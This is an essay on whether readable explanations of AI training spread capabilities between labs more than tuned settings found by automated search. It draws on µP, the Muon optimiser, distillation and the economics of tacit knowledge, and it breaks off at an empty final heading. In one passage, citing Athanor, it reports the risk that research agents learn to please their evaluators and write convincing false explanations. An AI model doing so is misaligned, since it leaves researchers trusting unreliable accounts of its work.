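# How explanations of AI training spread between labs, compared with settings found by automated search

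## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies that build large AI models ("labs" for short) do so by training them. A model begins as a very large set of numbers, most of them random, and a program adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model gets good at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. A training run is one such process from start to finish. A small run takes minutes on a single chip. A run for a leading model is expensive. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from his company Anthropic, at a few tens of millions of dollars. After the long first run, labs usually add shorter rounds of post-training, which shape how the model behaves.

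AI systems now do some of the research into how to train models. They can produce settings that score well on a test with no explanation of why, or an explanation that people can read of why a setting has the effect it does. According to one argument, the explanation is more dangerous to publish because every lab can use it, while the tuned settings help only the lab that found them.

### What a lab chooses when it trains a model

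Before a run starts, somebody has to settle a long list of choices. How many layers should the model have? How much text should it process before each adjustment, and how large should each adjustment be? A configuration is one particular set of answers. A real one appears in the work of Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, who experimented on a small language model of about 50 million adjustable numbers, built from open code by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. They extracted 14 settings from the training script. Five of them:

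| Setting | What it controls | Default | Range tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Number of layers in the model | 8 | 4 to 24 |
| Total batch size | Units of text processed before each adjustment | 524,288 | 65,536 to 2,097,152 |
| Matrix learning rate | Size of each adjustment to the main blocks of numbers | 0.04 | 0.005 to 0.2 |
| Weight decay | How strongly training pulls the numbers towards zero | 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 |
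| Warmdown ratio | Share of the run over which the adjustments shrink | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.8 |

A lab's training stack is the code, hardware, data pipeline (the programs that collect, clean and order the text), model design and default settings it uses to train a model. Ferreira and colleagues had a tiny one, with a single Nvidia H200 chip, a public collection of web text and one script. Karpathy's setup was 630 lines of Python. The code behind a frontier model is orders of magnitude longer, as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, and each lab has its own.

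### Search and explanation

Black-box search means trying many configurations, or many changes to the code, and keeping those that score best, without needing to know why they do. The search program proposes a configuration, trains a model with it, scores the model, then keeps or discards the configuration and proposes another.

Ferreira and colleagues gave each trial five minutes and each search method 24 hours. Their score was bits per byte, roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Karpathy's defaults scored about 0.991. Picking settings at random reached 0.9873, averaged over three repeats. An established method called TPE, which uses earlier trials to estimate where good settings lie, reached 0.9768 after about 317 trials per repeat, an improvement of about 1.4% over the defaults. Part of TPE's advantage over random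 picking came from avoiding crashes. Many configurations need more memory than the chip has, and the researchers gave each of these failures a penalty score of 100. Random search crashed in 56% of its trials and TPE in 11%. TPE has no representation of memory, but the penalty scores steered it away from configurations likely to crash.

In some newer searches, a language model proposes the changes. Karpathy let an AI coding agent edit his training script for two days, in a system he named autoresearch. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, which also sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Kahn notes that such an agent can read research papers and form hypotheses, which older automatic methods could not do, so the label "black box" describes it less well. The agent may well write down a reason for every change, but the system keeps a change when the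 score improves, whether or not the reason is true.

An explanation is a human-readable account of why a training choice has the effect it has, one that lets a reader predict the effect of other choices. "Nine layers beat eight" is readable, but it isn't an explanation because it doesn't let a reader make such predictions. In the case of the memory crashes, someone who knows that memory use grows with the depth of the model and the amount of text it handles at once can predict which configurations will crash, and can redo the calculation for a chip with half the memory. TPE's log of trials on one chip is much less useful for predicting crashes on a different chip.

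Networks that generate images used to leave a faint checkerboard pattern on them. A 2016 article, *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced the pattern to the step that enlarges the image. The network builds the larger image from overlapping patches, and when the width of a patch is not a multiple of the spacing between patches, some pixels are covered by more patches than others. A designer who has read this explanation can work out which patch sizes will cause the problem in a network she has never trained.

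Chris Olah, who co-wrote the article, works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), summarized Olah's views on whether such work makes AI safer in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Olah endorsed the summary in the comments, where he also named the checkerboard article as the best candidate to date for a case where understanding a model had made models more capable. He added that the gain was less in benchmark scores than in getting models to do what their designers intend.

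### What a finding is worth, and to whom

Researchers often measure a finding by its compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance. In Amodei's example, a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and a 2x multiplier reduces the cost of reaching the same score to $5 million. He says every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often around 1.2x, sometimes around 2x and once in a while around 10x. Small multipliers compound when they are independent of each other, so four of 1.2x give 1.2⁴, or just over 2x. Karpathy's 20 changes together give a multiplier of about 1.1x on a small model.

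The effect across the field is large. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computation language models needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year.

According to Amodei, labs use an efficiency multiplier to train a smarter model instead of saving money, and they spend as much as before, or more. In practice, a finding about efficiency is therefore also a finding about capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do.

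Capabilities spillover is a problem for safety research. The term means an increase in what AI systems can do, at any lab, that results from work done for another purpose, such as safety. Suppose a safety team works out why certain training data makes a model get facts wrong more often. If a second lab reads the explanation, picks better data and trains a stronger model for the same money, that improvement is spillover.

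### Why anyone asks AI systems to explain training

People who want safer AI accept some of this risk because nobody writes a model line by line. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety research group, says in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers are "sort of growing it". Labs learn much of what a model is like by testing it after training, but safety researchers would like to know sooner. If they understood why a training choice leads to, say, dishonest answers, they could fix the problem before anyone builds the next model. In a separate essay on how opaque models are, Amodei calls finding out how they work a task "of overriding importance".

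According to Hubinger, Olah hopes for what he calls deliberate design. At present, researchers try techniques on benchmarks and keep what works. With better tools, they might build systems whose workings they understand, and so foresee how those systems fail. *Chris Olah's views on AI safety* illustrates a second, subtler benefit with an analogy to bridges. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge, but those who have seen a proper structural analysis will notice when it is missing.

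AI systems should do the explaining because there are so many experiments to explain. An agent can run hundreds in a couple of days and log them all. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system of the same name in which AI agents research post-training on their own. It suggests that the first systematic understanding of how post-training shapes a model may come from such agents rather than from people. Each campaign leaves a record that links every decision to the evidence the agent had and the result that followed, but a person or an agent still has to turn that record into an explanation. *Athanor* also warns about agents that learn to please whatever evaluates them. An agent rewarded for convincing explanations could produce false ones, which would probably spread between labs about as well as true ones without helping anyone.

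### The argument in five premises

No author seems to have set out the whole case for treating explanations as the riskier product. The version here combines claims that different people have made separately.

1. Explanations pass easily from one lab to another, through papers and through staff who change jobs.
2. A lab that receives an explanation can turn it into better models.
3. Configurations found by black-box search lose their value outside the training stack that produced them.
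4. So an explanation raises capabilities across the industry, while a search result raises them at one lab.
5. So the publication of AI-generated explanations needs more care.

The evidence on premise 1 is in two sections, one on papers, code and released models and the other on researchers who change employers. The evidence on premise 2 is in the section on reproducing a gain from a description, and the evidence on premise 3 is in the section on whether search results stay where they were found. The evidence on premise 4 is in the section on what one shared explanation adds. The section on publication deals with premise 5.

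Premise 1 has the most published support. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe algorithmic insights as "often conceptually compact, broadly applicable, and easily transferable", and list casual conversations and conference talks among the ways they leak. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the *lock down the labs* section of Situational Awareness that a spy need only go to a San Francisco party or look through the office windows. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that non-disclosure agreements and trade secret law can protect specific information but do not stop people from taking methods and general insights with them when they leave.

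All of these works, though, cover more than explanations. RAND's "insights" include any technique or design know-how that improves a model, so a recipe that works for unknown reasons would qualify. The works therefore support the claim that explanations spread between labs, but provide little evidence on whether they spread better than settings do. Being readable is different from being portable, and a configuration of fourteen numbers is, if anything, easier to take out of a lab than an explanation. The contrast between the two therefore has to come from premise 3, which concerns how much the numbers are worth once they reach another lab.

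Premise 3 has a plausible mechanism. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) lists reasons an innovation might fail to spread, including that it is specific to a firm's combination of models, hardware and agentic scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent. It also lists proprietary data and secrecy, but secrecy can hold back an explanation as easily as a configuration, so it doesn't support the contrast. Karpathy's setup shows how a result can become specific to a machine. Every trial lasts five minutes, so a faster chip processes more text per trial and may need a different configuration to get the best result. His 20 changes did carry over to a larger model, which is slight evidence against the premise, although he was still using his own code. The search procedure also spreads even where its results don't. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on his company's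 data and, by his own account in Kahn, got a 19% improvement from 37 experiments.

Premise 2 is contested. When DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released a cheap and strong model at the end of 2024, Amodei expected American and Chinese labs to apply its efficiency innovations soon, "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them". That qualification matters because an explanation adds nothing at a lab that already has the idea. *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on what people inside AI companies know that outsiders don't, takes the sceptical side. It argues that these companies have little "secret sauce" and that algorithmic advances have been the least important kind of inside knowledge. As evidence, it cites openly released models that are not far behind the closed ones. If so, ideas do spread, and for the same reason one more published explanation may change very little.

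Even if we accept the first three premises, premise 4 is based on how many labs benefit and leaves out how much each one gains. Suppose an explanation gives ten labs a 1.2x gain, while a configuration gives the leading lab alone a 2x gain. The explanation does more to raise the industry as a whole, but the configuration pushes the most capable model further, which makes it more worrying to someone who mainly fears that model. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) offer a way to measure this, because they estimate progress shared across the field separately from advantages that belong to one developer and express both as multiples of compute.

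Premise 5 needs a value judgement that the other four do not supply. It assumes that when an explanation spreads, the harm from wider capabilities outweighs the safety benefit that spreads with it. Olah made the opposite bet. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* says that his work probably does speed up capabilities, but he reasoned that the good and the bad arrive together. If design based on understanding beats automated search, capabilities accelerate, but the field also shifts towards methods that make models easier to align with what people want. If search wins, his work does not accelerate capabilities and is still useful for auditing models for faults. In 2019 he thought search was well ahead, and he said he would be more cautious if interpretability already seemed to be accelerating capabilities. Interpretability researchers were again arguing over what to publish in 2023. Olah compared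 two ways of building a better model, but his comparison did not cover how far the results of each would spread between labs, which the reconstructed argument depends on.

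## Being readable and being portable are different properties

Unlike a tuned configuration, an explanation can be understood by an outsider and may stay useful outside the lab that found it. These two properties need separate definitions and tests, although they are treated as one in the argument.

A finding is legible if a competent person who did not make it can read it, understand it and restate it, including why it works. The definition includes the reason because anybody can read and repeat a list of forty numbers without knowing why they work. A finding is portable if it still helps on another training stack. To check whether a finding is legible, a lab could ask an outside engineer to read it, explain it back, and predict what would happen if one of the choices changed. To check whether it is portable, somebody has to train a model with it on the other stack and measure the gain,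 which they can do without understanding the finding.

Both properties come in degrees, but a yes-or-no version gives four kinds of finding:

| | Portable | Stack-bound |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A rule for scaling the learning rate with the width of the model | An account of why one lab's own data loader causes loss spikes |
| Unexplained | An optimiser program, found by search, that works widely for unknown reasons | A table of forty tuned settings for one model size and one cluster of chips |

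The learning-rate rule is real and the other three findings are hypothetical. A data loader is the program that feeds text to the model, and a loss spike is a sudden jump in the model's error during training. Suppose one lab's loader repeats the same few files after every restart, and the error jumps when it moves on to new text. Any engineer can follow that account, but it is no use to a lab whose loader doesn't have the fault. An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the model's numbers after each batch of text. Suppose a search through thousands of small programs turns up an optimiser that speeds up training for most models, and nobody can say why. Any lab can paste it into its code. (Searches have produced real optimisers, which come up in the section on whether search results stay with the lab that found them.)

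The argument in effect compares the learning-rate rule, which is both readable and portable, with the forty settings, which are neither. That comparison can't show which property causes capabilities to spread to other labs. The data loader and the optimiser can, because each has only one of the properties. Publishing the lab's account of the loader, which is readable but not portable, wouldn't raise capabilities elsewhere, whereas publishing the optimiser, which is portable but not readable, would raise them wherever people train similar models. A policy of withholding explanations and releasing unexplained search results would therefore make the wrong choice in both cases.

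Someone who accepts the argument could answer that such cases are rare. If you know why a setting works, you can adjust it to new conditions, so readable findings should usually be portable. The learning-rate rule partly supports this answer.

### From width 256 to width 4,096

The width of a model is the number of values each layer passes to the next. Suppose a lab has tuned a small model of width 256, found that a learning rate of 0.01 works best, and now wants to train a model of width 4,096. Nobody can tell from 0.01 alone what rate the larger model needs.

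*Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) gives a rule for adjusting the learning rate when a model's width changes. The rule is part of maximal update parametrization, or µP, which sets each layer's starting values and learning rate according to its width. With Adam, a common optimiser for language models, the learning rate for the hidden matrices (the big blocks of numbers between the first and last layers) is proportional to 1/width. A rate of 0.01 at width 256 therefore becomes 0.01/16 = 0.000625 at width 4,096, which is 16 times as wide.

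Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the results, where n is the width. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the total grows only as √n. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes mostly add up, and their total grows as n. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the error signal, so one step shifts the unit's output by about the learning rate times the width. At width 256 and a learning rate of 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 256 = 2.56, in units of a typical input. At width 4,096, the same rate would give a shift of 40.96, sixteen times as large as the one the lab tuned for. Dividing the rate by sixteen, to 0.000625, brings the shift back to 2.56.

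The 0.01 is only an illustration, but the two widths come from an experiment by Yang and colleagues. They ran a random search on a model of width 256, with about 40 million adjustable numbers, and used the settings it found to train a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with a width of 4,096 and 6.7 billion adjustable numbers. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the main training run. Their model beat the published GPT-3 of the same size and did about as well as one twice as large. Some of that gain may have come from other differences, since the published model used a different attention mechanism (the part that relates words to each other) and lower numerical precision.

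A smaller experiment on translation gives a cleaner comparison. For the same computing budget, the researchers could try 5 configurations on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Over 25 repeats of each search, tuning the small model and applying µP gave a median score of 35.33 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, against 35.00 for tuning the full model directly. When they copied the small model's settings across without µP, training diverged (the error grew out of control). The same happened with BERT, an older language model, at both of the sizes they tried. As one would expect of the table of forty settings, the copied numbers failed even within one team's own code, when only the size of the model had changed.

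In these experiments, random search found the settings, and the explanation let the researchers use them on a model of another size. So explanations and searched settings can work together, though the argument sets them against each other. A lab that learns the rule from a paper gets more out of its own black-box searches, because it can run them on a small model, which takes less compute.

### How far the rule holds

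The division by 16 works only as part of the whole scheme. The last layer also needs smaller starting values, the attention calculation needs a different scaling factor, and the learning rate for the first layer stays constant as width grows. If an engineer shrinks the learning rate for the entire model, the first layer, which turns words into numbers, learns almost nothing when the model is wide. The division also depends on the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent, a simpler method than Adam, the learning rate for hidden matrices does not change with width.

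Yang and colleagues also found that settings generally carried over if the small model had a width of at least about 256 and a depth of at least 4, and trained for at least 5,000 steps on batches of at least 32 sequences of 128 units of text. Only experiments supported transfer to deeper models, and it failed for one common arrangement of the layers. The scheme does not cover settings that stop a model from memorising its data, such as weight decay, because their best values depend on the amount of data. Tuned values also might not carry over to different data or tasks.

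That last limit matters most for spread between labs. A second lab with its own data can reuse the rule, but it can't rely on 0.01 being the right value. It has to run its own search on its own small model and then apply the rule.

Researchers have since extended µP to other designs. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) adapts it to networks in which the signal splits along several routes, by fixing the average size of the updates over the whole network. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across width came from Hayou in 2026, and it covers linear networks, which are far simpler than the networks labs deploy. By then, engineers had been able to use the rule for about four years.

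Other recent work questions this explanation. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found in large-scale experiments that µP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. For the rest of the run, weight decay keeps the updates in proportion across widths. They conclude that µP works mainly as a form of warmup, the common practice of starting with small adjustments and increasing them, and that a modified warmup schedule can largely replace µP. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which µP's benefit appears mostly early in training unless engineers also adjust weight decay.

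*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that weight decay made the loss of large models easier to predict from small ones, but in runs with a fixed number of steps it left very wide models further from the best achievable loss. Some stable setups transferred reliably without weight decay, and adding weight decay alone did not fix unstable ones. How to scale weight decay remains an open question.

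So the rule may have spread successfully even though the explanation that came with it was partly wrong. This weakens the claim that findings are portable because people understand them. A lab that believed the 2022 explanation could have used the rule successfully and still been wrong about what would happen if it switched weight decay off. Understanding clearly helped Yang's group find the rule, since they derived it from theory before testing it, but the labs that used it afterwards needed to know how to apply it more than why it worked.

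### What it costs to move knowledge

Philosophers and economists have long studied why some knowledge is easier to transfer. Most of their cases come from medicine, farming and manufacturing, so applying their findings to AI training is an extrapolation.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observed that a cyclist can ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong idea of how he keeps his balance. The cyclist's know-how is tacit, meaning he uses it without having written it down, and such know-how passes mainly between people who work together. Polanyi also described medical students who learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks but cannot use that knowledge until they have practised at the bedside. In his view, every written statement depends on tacit knowledge, because readers have to work out for themselves how it applies to their own case.

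This predicts that some knowledge is lost when an explanation spreads. Someone who reads about µP learns the rule but may not know which parts of her own unusual model count as hidden matrices, or whether a failed run means that the rule is wrong or that her code has a bug. Yang and colleagues did write down one practical check: wider models should do better from early in training, so if they don't, the engineer should suspect her implementation. The prediction for configurations is more surprising, because a search program that has tried 300 settings has no unwritten skill to leave out, and its log can be a complete record of what it did. Any tacit knowledge that matters belongs to the people who built the stack around the program.

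The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that people call too much knowledge tacit. *To Know is to Be* (Bartholomaei, 2005) sets out their scheme as a diagram with three branches: knowledge that people have already put into words, knowledge that they could put into words but have not, and knowledge that nobody can put into words. Codifying knowledge means writing it down in a form that others can decode, which requires a "codebook", a shared set of terms and conventions. Sometimes a group knows its codebook so well that nobody consults it, and a visitor then mistakes written knowledge for tacit knowledge. Kimble explains in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* that these economists see codification as a matter of cost and benefit. Creating a new codebook is expensive, but adding to an existing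 one is much cheaper.

Machine learning already has a codebook in its mathematical notation, standard software and common vocabulary, so on this theory explanations of training should take little effort to write and even less to pass on. They may also become more common. Steinmueller (2022) points out in *Economics of knowledge codification* that the boundary between tacit and codified knowledge moves as the technology for codifying improves. An AI agent that logs its experiments and writes up the reasons would be such a technology.

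A configuration is fully written down as a file of numbers, but the effect of those numbers depends on the training stack. An outsider who has the file but not the code can read every number without knowing what it does. For example, the effect of the default matrix learning rate of 0.04 in Karpathy's script depends on his optimiser and starting values. In a program that divides the rate by the model's width before using it, the same 0.04 produces much smaller adjustments.

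Kimble also reports Duguid's objection that if a message needs a codebook, the codebook needs another one to explain it, and so on without end. At some point a reader has to understand without further instructions, which brings back Polanyi's tacit knowledge. The objection is sound for human readers, but it has less force for a configuration released with its code, because a computer can run both without understanding either. A released training script is therefore much more portable than a leaked list of settings, even though neither contains an explanation.

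Portability can also be measured as a cost instead of judged as a yes or no. Von Hippel's *“Sticky Information” and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994) defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the cost of getting it to a particular place in a form that a particular user can use. The same finding can therefore be sticky for one lab and not for another. The paper cites a study by Teece of 26 international technology transfers, in which passing on and absorbing know-how made up between 2% and 59% of the total project cost, with an average of 19%. Some of the difficulty comes from details that nobody thinks to mention. One scientist, interviewed about copying a gravity-wave detector, said that the way the builder glued certain parts might turn out to be critical, but the builder might forget to mention that the technician always put a journal on top of them as a weight.

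Von Hippel also draws on the economist Richard Nelson, who in 1990 separated specific designs and practices from generic knowledge of how things work. Designs are often costly for outsiders to acquire and learn to use, while generic knowledge costs relatively little to pass on because professionals share a systematic way of describing it. Nelson's distinction is the closest economics comes to the argument about AI training, and it supports the view that explanations are what spread.

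Two of von Hippel's other examples show why it doesn't settle what happens to configurations. American seed companies and research stations bred hybrid corn separately for each locality because soil, rainfall and pests differed. The breeding method spread while the seed stayed local. The forty settings are like the corn, so the theory predicts that each lab will borrow the search method and run it itself. A paint manufacturer, by contrast, can mix an exact shade of green and ship it to an artist who knows nothing about the chemistry. The optimiser found by search is like the paint. The two cases differ in how much local information went into the product, not in whether it came with an explanation, since neither did.

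The remaining theory concerns the receiving lab. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. This ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. The paper cites research showing that firms which do their own research and development make better use of outside knowledge. One expert who follows the literature may not be enough, because colleagues need some background to use what the expert passes on.

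In one study of people learning to program, almost all of them wrote new programs by imitating examples, and those who understood why the examples worked did better. A lab that receives a configuration without an explanation is like a learner who copies an example without understanding it. It can use the settings as they are, but it will struggle when something has to change. An explanation would help it adapt, if its staff know enough to follow it.

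If this holds for AI labs, a published explanation will help some labs more than others, even though all of them can read it. A company that does little training research may read about µP and get nothing from it. Labs that already run many training experiments can use the explanation best, but they are also the most likely to have found the same thing themselves. The largest gains may therefore go to labs somewhat behind the leaders, which have the skill to apply the idea but have not yet discovered it.

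## Spread through papers, code and released models

Before a published finding can improve a large model at another lab, someone there has to read the paper and think the finding is worth trying. They then have to test it on a small model, adapt it to their lab's code and hardware, and persuade their colleagues to rely on it in a full-scale training run.

Findings are lost at every step, and some begin to spread late. OpenAI had its language model GPT-3 for months before it published the paper, and DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had a rival called Gopher for about a year before publishing. Readers have also learned to be wary of published findings. Researchers have spent a decade trying to beat Adam, the standard optimiser, and in the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) the researcher Michael Crawshaw calls the results a "giant graveyard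 of algorithms that nobody uses". Often the inventor had compared the new optimiser with a badly tuned Adam, so the gain vanished when a reader compared it with a well-tuned one.

Other gains hold on small models but shrink on large ones, or need more engineering than they are worth. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on how labs with little computing power compete, suggests that the labs with the biggest runs may stick to tested recipes because they lose more if an untested change fails. Even a lab that knows exactly what to do must wait perhaps three months for a new run to finish.

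### Muon, from a speed contest to large models

Muon, an optimiser that has begun to replace Adam, went through all of these steps in public. It came out of a contest, based on Andrej Karpathy's open code, to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The record table in *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, starts at 45 minutes on 28 May 2024. Nine days later Keller Jordan cut the time to 31.4 minutes, mostly by tuning the learning rate and changing how the model represents the positions of words. On 4 October he and a collaborator introduced Muon and reached 24.9 minutes.

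The contest also dealt with the problem of badly tuned comparisons. Anyone who could tune Adam well enough to match Muon could have taken the record by switching back to Adam, which takes less time per step. Seven different people set the next 12 records, and none of them switched back.

An optimiser's proposed change to one block of a model's numbers is a grid, or matrix. Any matrix can be split into separate directions, each with its own strength. Jordan's group noticed that in language models a few directions had nearly all the strength. Muon keeps the directions and makes their strengths roughly equal. If the proposed change is M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ holds the strengths, Muon applies UVᵀ instead.

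Finding U and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales M down until no strength exceeds 1, then puts it five times through a formula that acts on each strength x separately:

f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A strength of 0.01 ends at 0.70, so the tenfold difference between the two has almost disappeared. The results needn't be exactly 1, because Jordan's group found that anything between about 0.7 and 1.3 did no harm.

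Jordan published Muon's derivation and working code in 2024. He explained in detail how Muon evens out the strengths of the directions in each update, but was tentative about why that helps. He guessed that the weak directions matter for learning and that other optimisers give them too little weight. He left open whether Muon would work on models with more than 20 billion parameters, whether a lab could split its calculations across a large cluster, and whether it would help in post-training.

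Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) took up these questions at the Chinese lab Moonshot AI in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. They found that Muon's advantage faded as they trained larger models on more text. The model's weights, the numbers it learns, kept growing until they were too large for the chips' compact number format to represent precisely. The researchers tried a standard remedy, weight decay, on a model with 800 million weights trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Plain Muon learned faster at first, but Muon with weight decay ended with a lower error than both plain Muon and AdamW, the usual form of Adam with weight decay.

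The second change came from a short proof that, for a matrix with A rows and B columns, Muon's adjustments have a typical size of 1/√max(A, B). That is 1/64, or about 0.016, for a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, and half as much for a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix. Large matrices therefore trained too slowly, and small ones could become unstable. Liu and colleagues multiplied each adjustment by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which is 12.8 for the first matrix, to make the typical size 0.2 for every matrix. They chose 0.2 because AdamW's adjustments are usually between 0.2 and 0.4, so a lab that switches to Muon can keep the learning rate and weight decay it has already tuned for AdamW.

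Their third change adapted Muon to large runs, which split each matrix across many chips. Splitting suits Adam, which treats every number on its own, but Muon needs the whole matrix. In Moonshot's version, each chip collects the pieces, calculates the full update and keeps only the part it needs. The repeated work was acceptable for Moonshot's model. *Dion* (2025), a paper on a competing optimiser, argued two months later that it would become a serious bottleneck for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion numbers, trained on Meta's arrangement of chips. It put the overhead at only 0.5% if no chip repeats another's work. An engineer with a different cluster would have had to adapt the method further.

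By Moonshot's own measurements, the improved Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's training compute to reach the same performance, a compute multiplier of 1.9x. The section on reproducing a gain covers independent tests. Moonshot then trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens and released it along with the code.

| Date | What happened | Time since Muon's first record |
|---|---|---|
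| 4 October 2024 | Muon takes the contest record | |
| 24 February 2025 | Moonshot posts its paper on Moonlight | Under 5 months |
| July 2025 | Moonshot releases Kimi K2, a much larger model trained with Muon | 9 months |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek releases a model trained with Muon | About 18 months |

Moonshot, the lab that adapted Muon, took nine months to get it from a contest entry to a flagship model, and a rival took about twice as long. *MeqMuon* (2026) and the labs' own reports describe few changes along the way. DeepSeek kept Moonshot's weight decay and rescaling, and set the typical adjustment to 0.18 instead of 0.2. According to NVIDIA, the open model GLM-5 also used Muon. PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build models, now includes the optimiser, with Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's as two options. Engineers still have to choose which layers to use it on. *SOAP, Muon,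 and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, but that one type of layer trained better with AdamW.

Moonshot's rescaling depended on the explanation of Muon, because the researchers had to know what Muon does to a matrix before they could prove how large its adjustments are. They didn't need the explanation to add weight decay, since they saw the numbers growing and used a familiar fix that other people were adding to Muon at about the same time. They also copied the formula's three coefficients, a small configuration that Jordan's group had found by search, using what they called an ad hoc method. The coefficients worked just as well without changes on a far larger model, in another company's code and on its cluster.

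Jordan's write-up made the coefficients easier to improve later. It stated what the formula had to achieve, so mathematicians at the Flatiron Institute could ask which formula achieves it best. They solved the problem and called the result Polar Express. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates that Polar Express saved about one second in the speed contest, out of roughly 28 seconds saved by sixteen changes over three months. Contributors submitted those changes as code, and a competitor could run all sixteen without reading why they worked.

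### Catching up without the recipe

Muon's inventors published everything they had, but labs have also followed breakthroughs with little published about them. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, from limited public information within seven months of its release. OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), in September 2024, and several other labs had their own within months. Some of them used far less computation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, compared with a very speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

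These cases fit poorly with the argument about explanations, because the followers succeeded with little explanation. When one lab succeeds, the others learn that the approach can work and assign people to it. Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister did it in 1954. A lab reveals that its approach works when it announces a product, even if it never publishes a paper.

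Some followers were probably already working on similar models, and the history of GPT-3 suggests how much that head start matters. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 but did not release the trained model or its training software. DeepMind, which had already begun to build larger language models, had a better one in about seven months. Google took about 18 months to overtake GPT-3 with its PaLM model. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate attempt to match GPT-3, two years after the paper, and people still dispute whether its performance was close enough to count as a replication. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but only reached 20 billion parameters, against GPT-3's 175 billion.

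All four groups could read the same paper, so the paper can't explain the difference between seven months and two years. They differed in how seriously they already took large models, how much computing power they had and how many engineers knew how to use it. Meta and EleutherAI both got help with the engineering by building on Megatron-LM, software NVIDIA had released for training very large models across many chips. By one rough estimate, if OpenAI had released its own training code at the start, EleutherAI would have finished two months sooner, and Meta, which had the staff to do without it, only two weeks sooner.

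A formula that DeepMind published in March 2022 may have helped latecomers more than any code. It predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the number of tokens it trains on, so a lab can work out which combination reaches a given performance with the least compute. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens should do equally well. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so the total falls from 3.15 × 10²³ to 1.05 × 10²³, a compute multiplier of 3x that anyone could get from a paper. The formula is a curve fitted to experiments and doesn't explain why models behave that way, but labs with the computing power could use it immediately.

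Released models are another route. When a lab publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, other labs gain its abilities without learning how to train a similar model. They can also train their own models on its outputs, a method loosely called distillation. Training on R1's outputs improved several of Alibaba's open Qwen models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% after this training, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. About 4 billion tokens, or units of text, are enough for this kind of training. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

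Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs several times over. It is more doubtful about the benefit of copying innovations, partly because the leading labs copy too, which leaves relative positions much the same. Distillation has limits. Small models absorb less, some do well mainly on the tests their makers had in mind, and a lab that wants broad reasoning ability usually still has to run its own trial-and-error training. But a lab can get that reduction in compute from millions of answers without receiving any explanation, and the five-premise argument omits this route.

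### When understanding a network leads to a better one

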